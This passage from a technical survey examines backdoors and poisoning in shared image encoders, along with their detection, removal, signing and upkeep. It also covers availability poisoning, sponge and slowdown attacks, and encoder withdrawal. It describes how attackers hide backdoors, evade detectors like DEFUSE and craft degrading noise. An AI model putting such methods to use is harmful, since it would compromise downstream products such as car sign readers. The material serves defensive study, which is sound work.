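If a trigger makes an encoder treat a stop sign as a banana, then a picture rebuilt from the embedding should show a banana. DeDe and DEFUSE both use this idea. DeDe trains a decoder and measures how much the rebuilt pixels differ from the originals. But an embedding discards details such as position and background, so even a clean picture is rebuilt with quite different pixels.

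DEFUSE compares what the two pictures show:

1. The defender takes a public image generator, SDXL, and trains it to accept the suspect encoder's embeddings in place of a text prompt. Only some of the generator's weights change.
2. For each picture $x$ to be checked, the generator $G$ produces a new picture from the embedding $f(x)$.
3. A reference encoder $\phi$, DINOv2 in the main tests, embeds both pictures.
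4. The defender flags $x$ if the cosine similarity between $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(G(f(x)))$ falls below a threshold.

Against CTRL, comparing pixels ranked a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one about 61% of the time, while comparing DINOv2 embeddings did so 90% of the time.

Chen and colleagues tested DEFUSE on seven attacks, four that poison the pre-training data and three that alter the training. The share of triggered pictures it detected ranged from 75.5% for CTRL to 98.0% for Carlini and Terzis's attack on CLIP. Between 77% and 92% of the pictures it flagged had triggers. The detectors that failed in the same test scored about 0.5 on a measure where random guessing scores the share of triggered pictures, which suggests that half of the test pictures had triggers. If so, DEFUSE wrongly flagged between 8% and 23% of clean pictures, much like BackdoorIDS. When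 only 1% of the data had triggers and each method could discard at most 10%, DEFUSE worked well only against the attack on CLIP.

DeDe performed close to chance on four of the seven attacks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their larger images, which are harder to reconstruct than the 64-pixel ones in DeDe's original tests. Jin and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested seven defences. With a ResNet-50, DeDe reduced attack success from 87% to 18%, but it did so by rejecting images almost at random. It rejected 79% of clean images, and Jin and colleagues' figures imply that it rejected about 81% of triggered ones. With CLIP, it rejected 89% of clean images.

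An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can add noise to a triggered picture to make the rebuilt version seem more similar to it. In a test on 50 pictures, this lowered the chance of ranking a triggered picture as more suspicious than a clean one to 78%. Adding random noise before the check raised the chance to 90%. The attacker can also try to poison the generator's training set, but 30,000 triggered pictures, about 3% of the set, had little effect.

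DEFUSE can also replace a suspicious picture with a cleaned-up one. This cut BadCLIP's success rate from 88.9% to zero, but the classifier then labeled only 28.4% of the triggered pictures correctly. A sign reader is still dangerous if its wrong answers are random rather than chosen by the attacker. A generator trained on everyday photographs would also need further training to produce X-rays before the hospital could use it.

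### Comparing the encoder with independent ones

The Platonic Defense is based on the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the idea that capable encoders organise pictures in similar ways, even when trained separately, because they all learn about the same world. Chen and colleagues measured how far eight trained models agreed on each picture's ten nearest neighbours, and found substantial agreement among most of them. Untrained networks of the same designs hardly agreed, so the agreement comes from learning. If CLIP and DINOv2 both place a picture among stop signs but a suspect encoder places it among bananas, something is probably wrong with the suspect encoder.

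Embeddings from different encoders aren't directly comparable, so the defender trains a network to score how poorly the suspect encoder's embedding fits those of the reference encoders. This score is called the *energy*. The training data includes matched examples, which combine the suspect's and the references' embeddings of the same picture, and mismatched examples, which combine the suspect's embedding of one picture with the references' embeddings of another. A second version of the network learns to recover the suspect's embedding from a noisy copy using the references' embeddings, and can then replace a triggered embedding with one that fits the references. Neither network needs an example of the trigger.

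In a test of seven attacks on a DINO encoder, with DINOv2 and SigLIP2 as references, the replacement cut average attack success from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, far higher than with DEFUSE's cleaned-up pictures, and clean accuracy rose slightly, to 77.5%. The replacement worked least well against Noisy-Alignment, which still succeeded about 18% of the time.

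Some of this success may come from the reference encoders rather than the suspect one. The replacement embedding contains information from two good public encoders, which could explain why clean accuracy went up. Training a head only on the reference embeddings would show how much the suspect encoder contributes. The carmaker might reasonably ask why it should keep an encoder it distrusts when it has to run two trusted ones anyway. The defence makes more sense for a specialised encoder, such as one trained on X-rays, but embeddings from general encoders may agree less on X-rays than on everyday photographs.

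**The references must be clean.** Chen and colleagues tested this with four references, some of which they let the attacker corrupt:

| Corrupted references | Attack success rate | Accuracy on triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 62.5% |
| DINOv2 | 0.0% | 58.9% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| DINOv2 and AIMv2 | 0.0% | 49.1% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP2 | 70.3% | 4.1% |
| All four | 100.0% | 0.0% |

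The system tolerates some corrupted references but depends heavily on SigLIP2. This is a problem for a defence against single points of failure, because many builders already choose SigLIP2 as their main encoder.

The reference encoders must also be independent of the suspect encoder. Different companies can train on the same web pictures, so one set of poisoned pictures could plant the same backdoor in both the suspect and a reference. The two would then agree, and comparing them would miss the backdoor. DINOv2 helped choose DINOv3's training data, so neither is a fully independent check on the other.

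The paper also gives a formal guarantee. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the average energy of mismatched and matched examples, and let $\kappa$ measure how widely the energies spread around their averages. With a threshold halfway between the averages, the chance of missing a mismatched example is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\right),$$

and the same limit applies to false alarms. If $\gamma = 6\kappa$, the limit is about 1%. For an ideal scoring network, $\gamma$ is at least the *mutual information* between the suspect's and the references' embeddings, which is how much one reveals about the other. This is how convergence enters the proof.

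The guarantee is weak when the defender knows only the range of possible energies. In that case, the paper sets $\kappa$ to half the range. Since $\gamma$ can't exceed the whole range, it is at most $2\kappa$, so the limit never falls below $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. A useful limit requires evidence that the energies cluster tightly.

More importantly, "mismatched" here means that the suspect's embedding comes from an unrelated, randomly chosen picture, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. The proof doesn't cover a backdoor that turns a stop sign into another red road sign, which may produce an embedding that still fits the references fairly well. It also doesn't cover a backdoor that has no effect on the embedding until someone fine-tunes the encoder. The experiments are therefore better evidence for this defence than the theorem is.

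### Removing the backdoor from the weights

Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean pictures, because some of them may only detect the trigger. Jin and colleagues' version of MIMIC trains the suspect encoder to match the embeddings and internal activity of a reference encoder. MARTINI reconstructs triggered pictures and trains the model to label them correctly. Jin and colleagues tested all three against the Poison-then-Hide attack on a ResNet-50, then fine-tuned the repaired model on clean aerial photographs. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 87% of the time after fine-tuning.

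| Defence | Applied to | Success after repair | Success after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Released encoder | 0.2% | 60% |
| Fine-pruning | Finished product | 20% | 48% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Released encoder | 0.3% | 20% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Released encoder | 3.8% | 47% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Finished product | 0.3% | 7% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Finished product | 2.9% | 25% |
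| MARTINI | Poisoned model | 99.9% | 82% |

The low figures for released encoders are weak evidence that the repairs work, because the attack hardly ever succeeded there even before repair. The last column shows what a new customer would inherit. Fine-pruning's 20% for the finished product also overstates its benefit, because accuracy fell from 93% to 62%, and the fine-tuning that restored accuracy also restored much of the backdoor.

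MIMIC worked best with a clean version of the encoder as its reference, but a builder who has a clean version can simply use that. A builder without one might use a pruned copy of the suspect encoder as the reference, but the attack's success rate then rose back to 47% (±25 points). MARTINI's result may slightly understate its performance, because its starting figures match those of the poisoned model before the hiding stage, when the backdoor was strongest.

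A builder who repairs an encoder should therefore test it again after fine-tuning, but this is difficult because the builder doesn't know the trigger. Jin and colleagues could measure the rebound only because they had planted the backdoor themselves.

A 2025 method, two-stage symmetry connectivity, uses the fact that reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what a network computes. It finds a path between the original weights and a reordered version, using clean data to keep ordinary accuracy high along the path. It then takes new weights from a point partway between the two. Nothing on this path preserves the backdoor, so the backdoor tends to weaken. The method applies to self-supervised encoders as well as classifiers, but the seven-defence test didn't include it.

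Mudjacking, from 2024, is used after an attack. A customer reports a picture containing the trigger that its product got wrong, and the provider adjusts the encoder so that the trigger no longer works while other embeddings stay much the same. This suits a shared encoder well, because one victim's report can lead to a repair for everyone. But somebody has to be harmed first, notice the error and suspect a backdoor. For example, if a car's sign reader misreads a sign with a sticker on it, the carmaker may blame dirt on the camera.

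### What a signature proves

A builder can avoid some backdoors by checking where the weights came from. The publisher computes a hash of every file, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. Anyone who downloads the files can recompute the hashes and check the signature. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing and verifying models this way. It works with Sigstore, a system that ties signatures to an online identity and records them in a public log, so publishers don't have to keep a private key secure for years. Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue that year.

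A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain identity signed these exact files. It would protect the carmaker from a republisher who alters a clean encoder and passes it off as the company's. It would also expose files that an intruder changed on the download site, unless the intruder had also taken over the signing identity.

A publisher's signature on an encoder doesn't show that the weights are free of backdoors. The signature would still be valid if the publisher had unknowingly trained the encoder on poisoned web images or had planted a backdoor itself. Signing does make it harder for the publisher to deny later that it released a particular file.

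Signatures also no longer match after any change to the files, even a harmless conversion to another format, because the hashes change. Download figures from Longpre and colleagues show that converted copies are popular, and a builder who uses one has to trust the converter's signature instead. A fuller record would list each step from the training data to the final file, signed by whoever carried it out. Neither signatures nor a fuller record would help the photo library much, because it never receives the files and can't check which weights produced an embedding.

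### Getting a repair to products already in use

If the company finds a backdoor and publishes a repaired encoder, the carmaker's vehicles still contain their own copy of the old weights. The carmaker has to hear about the repair, test the new version and send an update to every car. Fine-tuning changed the weights of the hospital's encoder, so the hospital can't just replace the file. It has to do the work itself, either by repeating its fine-tuning on the repaired encoder or by repairing its own model directly. Jin and colleagues tested both approaches.

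Downstream users have much less work to do if the repair barely changes the embeddings of clean pictures. Let $f$ be the old encoder, $f'$ the repaired one and $h$ the carmaker's head. If $f'(x)$ is close to $f(x)$ for clean pictures, then $h(f'(x))$ will usually match $h(f(x))$, and the carmaker may be able to keep using $h$. The library could likewise keep most of its index, but it would still have to re-embed any pictures that carried the trigger. If it can't recognise those pictures, it has to re-embed everything.

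Repairs like MIMIC's move the suspect encoder's embeddings closer to those of a reference encoder. If the reference encoder embeds images differently, every head and index built on the old embeddings stops working properly, which gives downstream developers a reason to delay the update. Providers therefore have to choose between minimizing changes to the encoder and removing the backdoor as thoroughly as possible.

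Many builders would never hear about the repair, because the company can trace only published models derived from its encoder. Converted copies under other accounts would stay faulty until their owners replaced them. Some builders also pin the exact version of every file they use, which protects them against someone swapping the file but also keeps the faulty version in place.

If the company's warning includes the trigger, builders can test and protect their products, but anyone who prints the trigger can attack products that haven't been updated. If the company keeps the trigger secret, builders have to trust its claim that the update is urgent. The company could tell known customers first, as software makers often do with security flaws, but if it published the weights openly, it may not know who most of its customers are.

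## Loss of service, of quality and of the encoder itself

Availability, or timely access to a working encoder, can fail in three ways. The encoder can become too inaccurate to use, it can become slow or expensive to run, or its provider can withdraw it.

Researchers have published far less on these failures than on leaks and wrong answers. The experiments on ruined encoders used small image datasets. Most experiments on slowdowns tested supervised classifiers or language models rather than self-supervised encoders. The evidence on withdrawal comes mainly from providers' notices and regulators' orders.

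### Noise that spoils pre-training

*Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) introduced Contrastive Poisoning, the first effective untargeted poisoning attack on contrastive training. The attack adds faint noise to the pre-training images, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, to make the encoder worse in general.

The attacker chooses noise that makes the training task easier. If $f$ is an encoder, $\delta(x)$ the noise for picture $x$ and $L$ the contrastive loss, the attacker solves

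$$\min_{f,\,\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(f;\, x + \delta(x)\big)$$

by improving the encoder and the noise in turn. The noise gives the encoder a shortcut. It can match two copies of a picture by their noise without learning what the picture shows, much as SimCLR can match crops by colour. The attacker's calculation includes the cropping and recolouring, so the noise still works afterwards. In one test, a poisoned encoder gave two copies of a noisy picture almost the same embedding, but the embeddings of two copies of a clean picture could be at right angles.

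The table shows the accuracy of a linear head on a frozen encoder. The builder's own labelled pictures were clean.

| Pre-training data | Method | Downstream task | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | SimCLR | CIFAR10 | 91.8% | 44.9% |
| CIFAR10 | MoCo version 2 | CIFAR10 | 91.8% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR10 | BYOL | CIFAR10 | 92.2% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR10 | SimCLR | CIFAR-100 | 47.2% | 16.7% |
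| CIFAR10 | SimCLR | STL10 | 78.2% | 43.1% |
| 100 classes of ImageNet | SimCLR | The same 100 classes | 69.3% | 48.2% |
| 100 classes of ImageNet | SimCLR | STL10 | 82.0% | 67.8% |

Random noise of the same strength lowered SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR10 only to 90.4%. The damage also affected every downstream task tested, so a builder couldn't avoid it by training a new head on clean data.

However, the attacker had poisoned every picture in the pre-training set. He and colleagues also tried smaller shares, and compared the results with an encoder trained on the clean pictures alone:

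| Share of pictures poisoned | Accuracy with all pictures | Accuracy with only the clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| 5% | 89.6% | 89.5% |

When 20% or less of the pictures were poisoned, removing them changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Someone who spends $1,000 on expired web domains, and so controls perhaps 0.05% of a dataset, is therefore unlikely to ruin an encoder this way. The attack suits someone who supplies most of the collection. Even then, the company would probably notice the poor accuracy before releasing the encoder, and would lose the money it spent on the training run.

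The company could also try to remove the noise. The paper's best defence, matrix completion, deletes a quarter of each picture's pixels at random and fills them in from patterns in the rest. It raised accuracy on CIFAR10 from 44.9% to 85.6%, compared with 79.3% for adversarial training.

### The same noise as protection for pictures

People who don't want companies to train on their pictures can add such noise before posting them, with the aim of making any encoder trained on them useless. He et al. suggest the same for owners of whole collections, such as a hospital that shares X-rays.

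Noise designed to spoil supervised training often fails against contrastive training. An earlier method, unlearnable examples, cut a supervised classifier's accuracy on CIFAR10 to 19.9%, but a SimCLR encoder trained on the same pictures still reached 91.3%. The noise is similar for all pictures with the same label, which gives a classifier a shortcut but doesn't help an encoder match two copies of one picture. A company could therefore get around the protection by ignoring the labels during pre-training.

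Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, designed noise against both supervised and contrastive training. They compute it using a supervised classifier trained on images with the strong cropping and recolouring that contrastive methods use. This training also lowers the contrastive loss, so the noise works against both methods. Making the noise for CIFAR10 took 2.7 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 48 hours for a version of Contrastive Poisoning.

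| Pictures | Supervised, clean | Supervised, with noise | SimCLR, clean | SimCLR, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 95.5% | 18.9% | 91.3% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 63.9% | 13.6% |
| 100 classes of ImageNet | 77.8% | 5.1% | 61.8% | 5.2% |

The 5.2% isn't comparable with the results of He and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues also trained the heads on noisy pictures and then tested them on clean ones. A head can learn to rely on the noise and fail when the noise is missing. A company that trained a head on a small clean set might do much better.

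An artist who adds protective noise to her pictures can't ruin a web-scale encoder, because her pictures are a tiny share of the training data. She may still deprive the company training it of most of the benefit of using them, since in the tests where a smaller share of the data was noisy, encoders did about as well without the noisy pictures as with them. But the company could remove the noise with matrix completion or find older copies without it. The accuracy figures also don't show whether an encoder has memorised a protected picture.

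### Text that takes longer to process

Besides trying to slow down pre-training, an attacker can tamper with it to make the finished model more expensive to run, an attack called sponge poisoning. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) reports that an attacker who controls only a few of the training updates can make a model use more energy on every input. They warn that repairing such a model may cost more than most users can afford. If a republisher did this to an encoder, every builder who kept it frozen would pay for the extra energy.

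*Sponge examples* raise the cost without any tampering. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, found that two inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of energy and time, for two reasons:

- **Some text splits into more tokens.** A common English vocabulary divides the 16 letters of "Athazagoraphobia" into four tokens. A single typing error raises this to seven, and a string of 16 letters and slashes can take 16. The attention step in a transformer compares every token with every other, so four times as many tokens mean about 16 times as many comparisons.
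- **Some inputs produce fewer zeros inside the network.** Many chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that activates more neurons costs more.

An attacker without the weights can start with random inputs, measure how long the model takes to process each one, and repeatedly combine and alter the slowest. Shumailov and colleagues used 50 characters of text to increase the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Energy use and response time often rose about thirtyfold in the language models they tested, but the effect on vision models was weaker.

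The Azure result does not transfer well to encoders. A translator generates its output one token at a time, and an attacker can make that output longer. An encoder processes its input once and returns a vector of fixed length. OpenAI's CLIP software also pads short texts to 77 tokens and rejects or truncates longer ones, so every text it accepts takes roughly the same amount of computation to embed.

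This also explains why a picture can slow down a language model that contains an image encoder. *ChronoPatch* (2026) alters up to 5% of a picture's area so that several such models write longer and more repetitive answers. On one set of photographs, response times rose by 48% to 293% and energy use by 41% to 250%. The extra work comes from generating text, so a sign reader that uses the same image encoder but writes nothing wouldn't slow down.

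### Pictures that stop an encoder from taking shortcuts

Some vision transformers save computation by dropping image patches once they seem unimportant. In A-ViT, each patch collects a score at every layer, and the network drops the patch when the total passes a threshold just below 1. If a patch of blue sky gains 0.25 per layer, the network drops it after four layers. If an attacker's noise reduces the gain to 0.05, the total after all 12 layers is only 0.6, so the network processes the patch to the end.

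*DeSparsify* (2024) describes an attack that computes such noise for each picture while trying to keep the network's answer the same. SlowFormer (2023) adds the same visible square patch to every picture. Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the two attacks on three ways of dropping patches in *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (2026). The table gives billions of operations per picture, for networks that use 4.60 billion when they drop no patches. The last column gives the figures with *DeSparsify*'s defence, which limits how many patches each layer may process.

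| Method of dropping patches | Ordinary picture | SlowFormer | *DeSparsify* | *DeSparsify*, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT | 3.57 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 3.95 |
| ATS | 3.09 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.17 |
| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.20 | 3.27 | 2.36 |

The noise hardly affected accuracy, so a builder might notice only the higher costs. SlowFormer's patch lowered accuracy by more than 75 percentage points, so it is much more harmful as an evasion attack than as a slowdown.

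These operation counts overstate the delay. *DeSparsify* measured real hardware only for ATS, because the other two methods set unimportant patches to zero without removing them from the calculation. The results for one network on one graphics processor were as follows:

| | Time per picture | Energy per picture |
|---|---|---|
| ATS, ordinary picture | 12.8 ms | 2,663 mJ |
| ATS, attacked picture | 13.8 ms | 4,595 mJ |
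| No patches dropped, ordinary picture | 10.9 ms | 3,020 mJ |

The attack raised energy use by 72% but running time by only 8%. Even without an attack, the network ran faster with ATS off, because choosing the patches takes time. On this hardware, switching ATS off would therefore save time and lose only a modest energy saving. The result could differ on a phone or in a car.

An encoder that does the same computation for every picture is largely immune to these attacks. A standard vision transformer cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and passes all of them through every layer, so changing the pixels doesn't change the number of multiplications. Goyal and colleagues say that the attacks have little or no effect on networks whose computation has been reduced in a fixed way, for instance by permanently removing some weights. Sponge examples can still have some effect if the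 chip skips zeros.

Larger pictures also take more computation. Doubling the width and height gives four times as many patches and 16 times as many comparisons between them, so a service that accepts pictures of any size should shrink large ones before embedding them. Limits on the length of input text and generated answers also cap the computation per request. None of these limits stops someone from sending more requests, and a flood of ordinary requests would probably slow a service more than inputs that each take 8% longer.

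An attacker also needs time and computing power. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) points out that searching for sponge examples without access to the model's weights can take a very long time, partly because the target model slows down as the search succeeds. Attacks made for one method of dropping patches often fail on another, but noise trained against all three methods studied in *DeSparsify* worked fairly well on each.

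### Outages and retirement

The carmaker and the hospital have their own copies of the encoder, so their products keep working if the company's servers fail. The photo library relies on those servers. During an outage, it still has its stored embeddings but can't embed new searches or pictures. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year.

When a provider retires an encoder, customers lose the service permanently, but with advance notice. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its first text encoders in January 2024, and offered to pay for customers to embed their texts again with a newer model. In July 2025, Google announced that it would withdraw its text encoder text-embedding-004 in January 2026. Six months is enough time for many customers to switch, but each has to do the work itself.

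The work is necessary because a new encoder arranges its embeddings differently. The contrastive loss depends only on the similarities between embeddings, which don't change if all the embeddings rotate together. Suppose the old encoder puts stop signs at $(1, 0)$ and the new one puts them at $(0, 1)$. Both may recognise stop signs well, but the similarity between an old embedding of a stop sign and a new one is 0. A search for "stop sign" with the new encoder would miss pictures embedded with the old one.

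Embedding everything again is the most reliable solution. At the price Clarifai once charged, $3.20 per 1,000 pictures, ten million pictures would cost $32,000. The library also needs the original pictures, which it may have deleted to save space or protect its customers.

### Translating old embeddings

The library can reduce the cost by translating its old embeddings. It embeds a sample of its pictures with the new encoder and pairs each new embedding $b_i$ with the stored old embedding $a_i$. It then looks for a matrix $W$ that minimises

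$$\sum_i \|W a_i - b_i\|^2$$

and applies $W$ to the rest of the collection. This works even after the old service has closed, because the old embeddings are already in the library's index. The library can also learn the reverse translation and apply it to each new search, which leaves the stored collection untouched.

A translation can't restore details that the old encoder discarded, so the library benefits less from a better encoder than it would by re-embedding every picture. However, it can translate the index immediately and replace the translated embeddings gradually. The vec2vec method described earlier needs no matched pairs, but its translations are rougher, so it is more useful to a thief than to a library that can make matched pairs from its own pictures.

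The provider can make this easier by training the new encoder to be compatible with the old one. In 2020, Shen and colleagues proposed feeding the new encoder's embeddings to the old classifier during training and penalising the classifier's mistakes. The new embeddings can then be compared with the old ones, so customers can upgrade without recomputing their collections. But this requirement can limit the new encoder's performance, because it has to preserve an arrangement of embeddings that a weaker encoder learned.

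### Orders to delete an encoder

A regulator can also force a company to withdraw an encoder. Jia and colleagues mention the case of Ever, a photo storage app whose maker had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the company to delete the models it had developed with those pictures, as well as the face embeddings of users who hadn't expressly agreed to their use.

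Jia and colleagues cite this case in discussing data auditing, as a reason for individuals to check who uses their data. But if an audit leads to a similar order against a shared encoder, every customer may lose the service, including those uninvolved in the misuse, and could lose it much faster than in a normal retirement. The company could train a replacement without the disputed pictures, but the new encoder's embeddings wouldn't match the old ones.

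Copies are harder to deal with, because an order against the company doesn't automatically bind a carmaker that downloaded the weights years earlier. The FTC has tried to extend its orders to third parties in some cases. Its proposed 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required the chain to tell third parties to delete pictures from its face recognition system, along with any algorithms developed from them. If a similar order covered a published encoder, the carmaker might have to replace the encoder in every car, while anonymous downloaders might never hear about the order.

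### Preparing for the loss of an encoder

**Caching** means storing the embeddings of common searches, such as "wedding" or "beach", so the library can answer them during an outage. These embeddings remain compatible with the old index after the encoder is retired. Caching doesn't help with unusual searches or new pictures.

**A local copy** of the encoder protects against outages and retirement, if the provider allows one. The library could ask for a contract that gives it the weights if the service closes. It would then need its own hardware and would no longer get fixes from the provider. A local copy also doesn't make it lawful to keep using the encoder after an order to delete it.

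**Keeping a second encoder ready** protects against more kinds of failure, including a sudden drop in quality. If two services each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both will be down at the same time for only about half a minute a year. The carmaker can train a spare head for the second encoder in advance. The library needs a second index, which takes about 20 gigabytes for ten million pictures if each is represented by 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each. Storage is cheap, but embedding every picture twice costs much more.

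The two services may not fail independently. They could run in the same data centre, and a deletion order could apply to both encoders if they were trained on the same disputed photographs. A builder choosing a spare therefore needs to check its host and training data as well as its accuracy.
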